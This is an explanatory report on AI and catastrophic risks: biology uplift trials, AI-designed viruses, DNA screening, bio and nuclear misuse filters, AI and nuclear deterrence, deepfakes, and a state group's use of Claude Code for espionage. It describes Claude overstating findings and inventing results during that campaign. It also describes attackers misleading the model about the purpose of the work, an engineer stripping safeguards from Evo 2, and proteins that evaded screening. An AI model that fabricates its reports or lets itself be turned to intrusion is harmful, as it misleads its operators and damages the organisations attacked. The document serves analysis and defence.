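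Before the trial, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that tacit knowledge was overrated as a protection, and that safety assessments which rely on it may create false confidence. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. From this case and published accounts of work with viruses, they listed what a person needs to do to succeed at a technical project, and argued that a language model can put these things into words. After questioning three models from 2024, they concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

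Their example shows that a determined individual can complete difficult practical work. But it comes from chemistry, which Danzig thought depends less on hands-on feel than biology does. Brent and McKelvey also judged the quality of the models' instructions without watching a beginner try to follow them. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

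Part of the disagreement arises because "tacit knowledge" can mean several kinds of skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish muscle memory, expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. They also rank laboratory skills by their estimates of how long each takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a teacher or weeks without one. Following a whole procedure in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years.

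Jia and colleagues at SecureBio believe that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and conclude that inexperience is a weak defence against it. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including some still at high school, enter an annual competition in engineering living things.

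The trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive within eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye. But fewer than one in five people in either group completed the DNA task or produced the harmless virus, even though someone else had supplied the laboratory. Most biology students also have teachers, a working laboratory and colleagues to ask, so the number of biology degrees is a poor guide to what someone can learn alone.

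Jia and colleagues are probably right that basic technique is a weaker barrier than people have assumed. It is harder to say whether a beginner could avoid needing expert judgement. A person who follows a good procedure with ordinary luck may never encounter an unfamiliar failure, but a long project offers many chances to encounter one. Better AI would help in both cases if it gave sound advice, since someone could write down much of what makes up expert judgement.

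### Whether novices were the right people to test

Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, and it still failed repeatedly with biology. Someone with such training might need help with only one or two problems, and would be better than a student at noticing when a model was wrong. This is a serious objection to treating the trial as a measure of the overall danger, because AI could be of little use to complete beginners and still give a trained person the advice that makes a project work.

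In his essay for METR, Righetti accepts that the trial directly tested only one threat, that of a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. He wants researchers to start designing trials with experts, but says these would be harder, partly because experts are more difficult to recruit than students. If a trial tests whether AI helps a team create something new, there is also no established procedure to judge success against, and the work itself could be dangerous.

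There were still good reasons to begin with novices, who outnumber experts and are the focus of several developers' lower thresholds. An expert might also gain little from advice that would greatly help a beginner, so a trial with experts would provide separate evidence, which could be more or less alarming.

### The missing trial of newer models

By early November 2026, no laboratory trial had reported results for novices using models released that year. The evidence on those models comes mainly from tests of the models alone, and it does not suggest that they have mastered laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked AI agents to choose what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier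 experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it.

That test, by the company Gamow Labs, was small, and each agent tried each task only once. The marking scheme was based on the original laboratory's decisions, but a different choice might sometimes have been just as sensible. The test also measures professional research decisions, and a beginner copying a known procedure would face fewer of them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 tasks that are more routine. OpenAI built it partly because many existing tests use tidy charts and images from published papers, while everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

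Neither test can replace a trial with people, but such trials are slow. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year of concentrated work and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Righetti thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. He proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between.

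His plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial found that a model on a company's own servers was more dangerous than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards, but it could not do the same for a model that people had already downloaded.

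## AI-designed viruses and the screening of DNA orders

Many of the leading biological design tools work much like language models, and anyone can download them. DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T, and a genome is the complete set of genetic instructions of an organism or virus. A genome model learns which letters tend to follow which, and can generate new sequences with similar patterns. Other tools work with proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape a protein will take, and some newer tools design proteins for a chosen purpose, such as use in a medicine.

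### Sixteen working viruses

A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has taken this kind of design furthest. Led by the Stanford chemical engineer Brian Hie, the team used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. The team released a preliminary account in 2025, and *Science* published the reviewed study on 6 August 2026. Earlier AI design had produced single proteins or genes. A whole genome is harder to design because its parts must work together for the virus to reproduce.

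The team started from ΦX174, a well-studied virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature spark medical hope*, the models had first learned from the DNA of millions of organisms, and the researchers then trained them on about 14,000 genomes from ΦX174's family. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* reports that the team chose 302 to test. The researchers built 285, and 16 of those yielded viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026).

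About one design in 18 worked, a success rate that reflects the work of specialists as well as the models. The specialists chose the starting virus, arranged the extra training, selected the promising candidates, and built and tested them in a laboratory. If they had tested the models' output without filtering it, many more designs would probably have failed.

Some of the new viruses differed clearly from any known virus, with between 67 and 392 mutations compared with the closest natural strain, according to Financial Express. One might count as a new species under some definitions. Several killed bacteria better than ΦX174. A mixture of them also overcame three strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus, so the team hopes such designs could one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, though nobody has tried them in patients.

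### What this implies for viruses that infect people

The developers of the Evo models kept viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of the training data. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* points out that the experiment does not show that AI can create a human pathogen.

There are other reasons for caution in applying the result to people. ΦX174 has a small genome, about 5,400 letters long, and many of the viruses that cause human epidemics have genomes several times longer. The team could also tolerate a 94% failure rate because testing whether a virus kills harmless bacteria in a dish is quick and safe. An attacker would have no comparable way to learn whether a new virus spreads between people. Just as von Csefalvay said of nerve agents, an attacker doesn't need a new pathogen when dangerous ones already exist.

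Still, the experiment showed that a model can write a whole genome that functions, so doubts about that can no longer offer reassurance. The method isn't obviously limited to viruses that infect bacteria. With the right data and much more work, a later model might design viruses that infect more complex organisms, although nobody knows how much more work that would take. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University warned in an accompanying commentary that no rules yet guarantee the safe handling of AI-designed viruses. They asked governments to legally require screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

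### The check between a file and a molecule

A designed genome is only a text file until someone makes the DNA. Laboratories usually order it from specialised companies, though some now own benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA on the spot. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier checks what was ordered and who ordered it. Software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff can ask what the DNA is for, refuse the order or report it. The check is useful partly because it applies whether the design came from a textbook, a colleague or an AI model.

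Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be used for harm as well as for peaceful purposes. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House required researchers, as a condition of federal life-science funding, to buy only from suppliers that screen orders (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A year later a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

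Screening software has mostly looked for sequences that resemble known threats. But what a protein does depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. To test this weakness, a group led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign proteins and ran the new sequences through screening programs. Some got through, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, which describes the study *Science* published in October 2025. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not show that any of these proteins would be dangerous. The companies behind the software wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, and the updated programs caught many more of the redesigned sequences, but not all of them.

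Defenders found this gap first and narrowed it with a software update, which is reassuring. But design tools keep changing, and a later one might widen the gap again or open another. Someone has to pay for repeated testing and make sure that suppliers install the updates. Genomes with no natural counterpart raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, though, as IBTimes UK notes, nobody has shown that existing screening would miss a dangerous one.

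The obvious remedy is to screen for what a sequence does. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October that the federal standard would switch on 13 October from checking whether a sequence resembles listed ones to checking its function, and that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised suppliers. Comparing a sequence with a list is fairly mechanical, but judging its function requires a prediction, which may be wrong. A cautious supplier would catch some threats that a lenient one would miss, but it would also delay a lot of harmless research.

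### The American rules of November 2026

The White House replaced the whole framework on 5 November. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, analyzes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers.

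To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order above a minimum length, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will decide which sequences are of concern and will try to get test orders past the screening. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

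Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news story based on reporting in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, saying it would make DNA harder to misuse, but he thought some key terms were still vague and the minimum length left a gap.

The largest gap is that companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money can still buy from any supplier, including one that screens nobody. A supplier that also has federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but one that sells only to buyers without federal money has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that responsible firms already compete with firms that skip the checks. This helps explain why several large American DNA makers want a law that covers the whole market. In June,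 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a public letter supporting such a law, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a policy group that helped organise the letter. Both houses of Congress have bipartisan bills, but neither had become law by mid-November.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins also pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The government only encourages the makers of those machines to offer exchanges or buy them back. People can also alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. A future president could also rewrite the policy, since it rests on executive authority.

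Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening even without a treaty, to keep their access to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if these targets were met, up to a fifth of suppliers could still sell without full checks. If buyers knew which suppliers those were, screening by the rest would offer much less protection, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and public disclosures to leave buyers unsure which suppliers lack full checks.

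### Agents that operate the design tools

Biosecurity researchers used to treat language models and biological design tools as separate risks, expecting language models to help novices ("raise the floor") and design tools to help experts ("raise the ceiling"). *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 paper by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black published by the research institute GovAI, argues that AI agents are blurring this division. Running a design tool has generally required programming skill and some knowledge of biology. Agents can increasingly run the tools for their users, so a beginner may be able to use one, and a specialist can try far more designs.

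Ordinary research already includes an early example of the self-driving laboratories that the OPCW's experts described. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model, to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of ingredients for a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a harmless protein more cheaply is very different from making a weapon.

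An AI agent may also help someone remove a design tool's protections. One of the three GovAI writers, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a commercial coding agent to undo part of Evo 2's protection in one weekend. Righetti and colleagues think this added little danger in itself, because other public models already did better at the relevant tasks. This was also a single informal trial with no comparison group, run by someone who knew AI well. The result is still a serious warning for developers who rely mainly on withholding data, since anyone can change a downloaded model in private.

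Agents could eventually help people build new design tools too. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to make Boltz-1, a free model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. The cost of computing may not be much of an obstacle either. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 now.

But AlphaFold 2 learned from a public collection of protein structures that scientists had built up over decades for about $12 billion. If dangerous capabilities need data that nobody has yet collected, better programming will not supply it. Righetti and colleagues believe that data is probably a strong constraint but admit real uncertainty, because some narrow tasks may need much less of it. They therefore want new datasets on potential pandemic viruses restricted to approved researchers, and they also recommend that developers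 of powerful design tools check who their users are. Developers run biosecurity tests on fewer than 2.5% of the biological models they release, although more than 100 researchers have endorsed such testing.

### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some of the first evidence from a company of how biologists whose work raises weapons concerns use AI. It describes five cases involving Anthropic's model Claude. The people in all five were either working scientists in countries where the company does not offer its services or customers of resellers that hid their locations. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

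| Research | What Claude did | Effect of the biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, including how it spreads | Later edited research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data | Kept the work on weaker models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Drafted a grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
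| A catalogue of animal venoms and software for designing new ones | Helped develop both | Largely let the work proceed |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

The chikungunya and bird flu projects involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Such work can show which natural strains to watch for, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The goal of the venom project was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but it also covered molecules that cause paralysis. In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of some toxins and viral proteins vague in official reports. This is suspicious, but a scientist might have an innocent reason for secrecy, such as protecting unpublished work.

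The filter worked best against the uses it was built to stop. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two of Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judges that these gave limited, mostly clerical help. The filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, not to stop an expert from developing a new molecule that might become either a medicine or a poison.

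Anthropic says that in such technical fields "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". A stricter filter would therefore also block useful medical research, while a looser one would help more people whose aims are unknown. The company concludes that only approved users should have access to its most advanced biological capabilities, which would mean judging the person asking rather than the question. Vetting users would help with anonymous customers, but a scientist in a state weapons programme may have a real post at a respectable institute and may not know the programme's purpose. Anthropic notes that the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive science.

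The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application regained access within days of the account bans. The operator later turned to more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse.

These cases are better evidence that state-linked scientists want American AI models than that the models have brought anyone closer to a weapon. Anthropic largely agrees. It found about 35 research projects in 30 days of use linked to institutions of hostile states, and most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

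### Which safeguards stop a lone attacker, and which a state

Since each safeguard leaves gaps, Righetti and colleagues recommend using several together, and RAND proposed a layered defence in August 2026. How well this works depends on whether the layers fail independently. If three hypothetical layers each miss one attempt in five and their failures are unrelated, fewer than one attempt in a hundred gets past all three. But an attacker who can avoid all three in the same way, for example by owning a laboratory, is much less likely to be detected than that figure suggests.

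A person working alone depends heavily on other people's services, which may include a company's language model for advice, a DNA supplier, and perhaps a remote laboratory to do the work. Each of these companies could notice a suspicious request and refuse it. DNA screening is probably the strongest of these safeguards, because software cannot replace the physical material. It would be much stronger if it covered private buyers, but it would not help against someone who already had a natural pathogen. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, and the sender had no need to order synthetic DNA.

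A government can make its own DNA, keep its own collection of viruses and employ its own experts. Anthropic thinks the bird flu researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus. Screening by commercial suppliers would hardly affect such a group. Limits on AI models may slow the group down or push it towards weaker models, but a state can also run downloaded models on its own computers, where no company sees the requests.

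The ability to trace an attack deters states more than it deters individuals who expect to die or be caught, because a state has more to lose from being identified. Tracing is difficult even without AI. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the victims had been in a line downwind of a military plant, which had accidentally released the bacteria. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could make tracing harder because it might help to design agents that existing methods cannot trace, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire.

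Vaccines and well-prepared hospitals reduce the harm from an outbreak. Gronvall argues for spending more on both, since they would also help in a natural pandemic. But they cannot prevent the first infections, and a vaccine against a newly designed virus would not exist when the outbreak began.

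## Nuclear materials, hidden launchers and false information

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter to identify conversations in which someone may be using Claude to work on a nuclear weapon. The company developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads. The filter has to separate these conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, some of which involve the same physics.

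Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA had been testing Claude models since April 2024 to see whether people could misuse them, for example to develop weapons. Anthropic could not easily do this alone because much of the relevant information is secret. The NNSA then gave the company a shareable list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build the filter, which labels conversations as worrying or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email.

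To protect users' privacy, the developers tested the filter on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Together, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas harmful conversations are rare in real use. Only about 80 harmless prompts were left to test for false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of the 80. In a million harmless nuclear conversations, it would raise 30,000 false alarms.

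The filter raised some false alarms when it ran on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the filter works well in practice but gives no detection rate for real conversations. Such a rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the filter has missed. The invented prompts were also clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so the test gives little evidence of how well the filter detects people who disguise their purpose.

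### The material for a bomb

The filter protects information, but the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material for it. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, writes that even before the first nuclear test in 1945, the scientists who built the bomb knew that no essential secret would stop others from building one. A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only one form of uranium and one of plutonium are suitable, and producing enough of either takes large industrial plants.

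Biology is different because viruses and bacteria reproduce. Someone with a small sample can grow more, and some dangerous strains occur naturally. A group that cannot obtain fissile material cannot build a nuclear bomb, however good the advice it gets. The filter would matter much more if a group had stolen some material, or if a government already had it and needed technical help.

This obstacle does not apply to a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It can use the kinds of radioactive sources found in hospitals and industry, but it would cause far less destruction than a nuclear explosion.

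AI could also help countries design better nuclear weapons. In another essay in the same publication, Austin Long of MIT argues that this requires a great deal of data on how weapons perform, which the United States has from decades of testing. Russia, Britain and France might benefit too. China has the money and computing power but less test data, so it could advance quickly if it obtained more or resumed full-scale testing. A country starting from nothing would have no such data, so Long thinks AI is unlikely to do much to spread nuclear weapons. His argument covers weapon design, but not whether AI could help a government run or hide the plants that make fissile material.

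Because fissile material is so hard to replace, international inspectors concentrate on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, to make sure none has gone to a secret programme. AI could help by picking out satellite images or unusual readings for a closer look. The Federation of American Scientists counts some forms of verification among the safer nuclear uses of AI, because the consequences of a mistake are easier to manage. A person can check a suspicious image before anyone acts on it.

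Such tools would speed up inspections, but they could not force a government to admit inspectors. A wrong match might also lead to a false accusation, so inspectors would still need to visit the site or find other evidence.

### Break-ins and insiders

Someone who cannot make fissile material might try to steal it, and an enemy might try to disable the networks that control a country's weapons. NTI (2025) warns that AI, combined with large collections of personal data, could help attackers target the people responsible for nuclear security. For example, an attacker might use AI to find a guard to blackmail, or to impersonate an official whom the guard trusts.

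Parts of this have already happened separately. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, long before today's language models, damaged machines at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control system had no direct internet connection. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* describes how someone used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in 2025 to try to get information from other officials. These cases make an AI-assisted attack on a nuclear site plausible, but they are not evidence that one has occurred. AI is quickly getting better at breaking into computer systems in tests, but the tests usually involve simulated company networks, which may be very different from a nuclear site.

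One fear about command networks is that an intruder would mislead the people in charge. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that an attacker could corrupt the data used to train military AI systems. The systems might then give commanders bad information, and commanders would have trouble noticing because it is hard to see how such systems reach their conclusions. An attacker could therefore cause a disaster without gaining control of a weapon. This weakness exists only where commanders rely on AI, so governments can limit it by choosing where to use the software.

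AI can also help defenders find security flaws before attackers do, and NTI's *Risky Business* predicts that it will have both good and bad effects on nuclear cybersecurity. Its effect on insiders is harder to predict. The United States vets people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, which has had lapses. Panda thinks this vetting needs to cover more as AI enters command systems, partly because some people's behaviour has reportedly changed after they interacted with AI.

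### Why hidden weapons matter

A country with a second-strike force can retaliate even after a nuclear attack, so its enemies have little to gain by attacking first. *AI and ISR*, an essay on military surveillance, describes two ways to protect such a force. A country can harden it, for example by putting missiles in concrete silos, or conceal it in submarines and on trucks that move around. AI mainly threatens concealment, because it can search far more images and sound recordings than people can.

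Luisa Rodriguez says in a podcast introduction that some theorists think advanced AI could let one country find and destroy all of another's nuclear weapons at once. The first country to gain this ability could threaten its rivals with little fear of retaliation.

The danger could begin well before anyone had such an ability. In a crisis, a government that expected to lose its missiles might decide to use them first. To guard against a surprise attack, it might also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect incoming missiles, before any have landed. That would make its threat to retaliate more believable but also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

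Su and colleagues cite a Chinese study which found that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could threaten American submarines. The report proposed putting missiles on mobile launchers as a backup, but the Chinese study suggests that these may not be safe either.

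American planning may add to these fears. Military planners use the term "left of launch" for operations that stop a missile before it is fired. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that detailed intelligence from AI could make strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces more tempting. A country that expects such a strike has another reason to act early.

A country under attack may have very little time to judge what is happening. During their conflict in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The attack shows how a conventional weapon can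 raise fears of a nuclear one, even though AI had not uncovered any hidden nuclear weapons.

### How hard it is to find everything

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that an attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning while tracking every submarine in real time and destroying them all within minutes. It would also have to find any mobile launchers and keep track of them, since they may move before a missile arrives.

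The attacker would also have to be almost perfect. If a country had 100 mobile launchers and an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, it would rise to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. In practice the results would not be independent, because a flaw in the attacker's software could save many launchers at once and a breakthrough could expose them all.

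Submarines look safe for now. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the main technologies that might reveal them and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, could improve detection. Sanchez expects that improvement to be gradual. According to an MIT summary of his research, quantum sensors do not solve the problems that limit detection today, while lasers and sensors in space would need implausibly large advances. He concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. His evidence on AI comes from unclassified research, so he could have missed secret progress. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Navy tried AI-powered sonar during a large Pacific exercise in 2026.

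Underwater drones could search more of the sea, but they would have trouble reporting what they found. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of Brookings, a US research institute, says that physics limits the range, speed and volume of communication with such drones. This is a serious problem for an attacker who needs to locate every submarine at the same moment. The drones also face delays, with the US Navy's large Orca about five years late.

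People have worried before that new technology would make the oceans transparent. Cote (2019) argues that these fears have been unfounded, "at least from a US perspective". The qualification matters because some countries have noisier submarines or must send them through waters that their enemies watch closely.

Mobile launchers may be easier to find than submarines, since satellites can photograph roads but cannot see deep into the sea. In an argument discussed by War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson say there are too few pictures of launchers for AI to learn to tell them reliably from ordinary trucks. This objection could weaken as satellites collect more pictures.

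The side that is hiding can also use new technology. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, accept that constant surveillance could weaken deterrence, but point out that the same technologies offer new ways to deceive an enemy and warn of an attack. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, similarly argues that submarines can use better sensors and drones to protect themselves from whatever is hunting them.

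*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, gives a reason to be less confident. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at their bases in peacetime, so an attacker who achieved complete surprise might not have to search for them. The attacker would still need missile defences to stop whatever survived. The post says that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success, but suggests that AI could make it affordable to build thousands more. The argument depends on defences that nobody has built. Even so, the risk of a surprise attack gives Russia and China a reason to move their launchers out early in a crisis, which the other side could mistake for preparation to attack.

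There is therefore better evidence that people fear AI will expose hidden weapons than that it soon will, at least for submarines. Governments can still act on that fear even if it is mistaken. If they switched to launch on warning, their leaders would have less time to check whether other information was true.

### Fake video and audio in a crisis

Such information could include a deepfake, which is a realistic video, image or recording made or altered with AI. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, explains how one might reach a US president. If the early-warning system reports an attack, officials try to confirm it using satellite data and other secret sources, but they may also look at foreign news, social media and recent statements by foreign leaders. They then decide what to pass on to the president. A president may also see a deepfake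 directly on a phone, and does not have to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike.

Dumbacher suggests that a fake video could lead an American leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on US allies. A video is unlikely to cause a nuclear launch by itself, because it cannot make missiles appear on radar. The greater risk is probably that it would make a false alarm more convincing, or raise tensions so much that leaders already expect an attack.

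Similar fakes have already been made. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023 another fake made people believe that President Putin had ordered a full mobilisation. These cases are good evidence that people can make convincing fakes of national leaders during a war, but the public is much easier to fool than a government that can call its embassy or check its satellites.

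The closest case to a nuclear crisis came in October 2022, when Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb. In an article described by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Russia's campaign used deepfakes and other disinformation and risked a war with NATO. At Ukraine's request, IAEA inspectors visited the places that Russia had named and found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. But an inspection takes days, and fake evidence can spread in minutes. The Bulletin also describes three hypothetical scenarios by Herbert Lin in which AI-made falsehoods contribute to nuclear escalation.

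Software that detects fakes may help, but *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) argues for relying on institutions instead. Dumbacher's proposals mostly follow this approach. She wants intelligence agencies to record where information came from and tell leaders when AI has produced or altered it. Officials on emergency calls would use only verified material. She also suggests a president should have to consult congressional leaders before ordering a nuclear first strike, or wait while intelligence staff check the information behind the decision.

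If an attack is real, some missiles could be destroyed on the ground while leaders wait. Dumbacher thinks the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. A country with fewer weapons would find this advice harder to follow, especially if its leaders believed an enemy had already located those weapons.

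## Cyberattacks carried out largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers. Over the next ten days the company worked out that someone was using the agent to break into other organisations' computers and steal information. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) presents the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention.

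The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It banned the accounts, warned the organisations and contacted the authorities.

### What the people did and what Claude did

The attackers first built a software framework to run the campaign. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the job into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. The attackers had misled these copies about the purpose of the work. The copies examined networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. They mostly used ordinary security-testing tools that anyone can get.

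Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from examining a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They made perhaps four to six important decisions per target, according to Anthropic's online summary. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

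The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as work. Anthropic based it partly on the number and pace of requests, which favours a machine that can make several a second. The figure also covers only tactical work, so it leaves out building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest part of the whole system. Yet the online summary applies the figure to the entire campaign.

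Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This roughly fits the estimate, because if people supply only 10–20% of the effort, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

Attackers would also have to deal with the model's mistakes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

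### Doubts about the evidence

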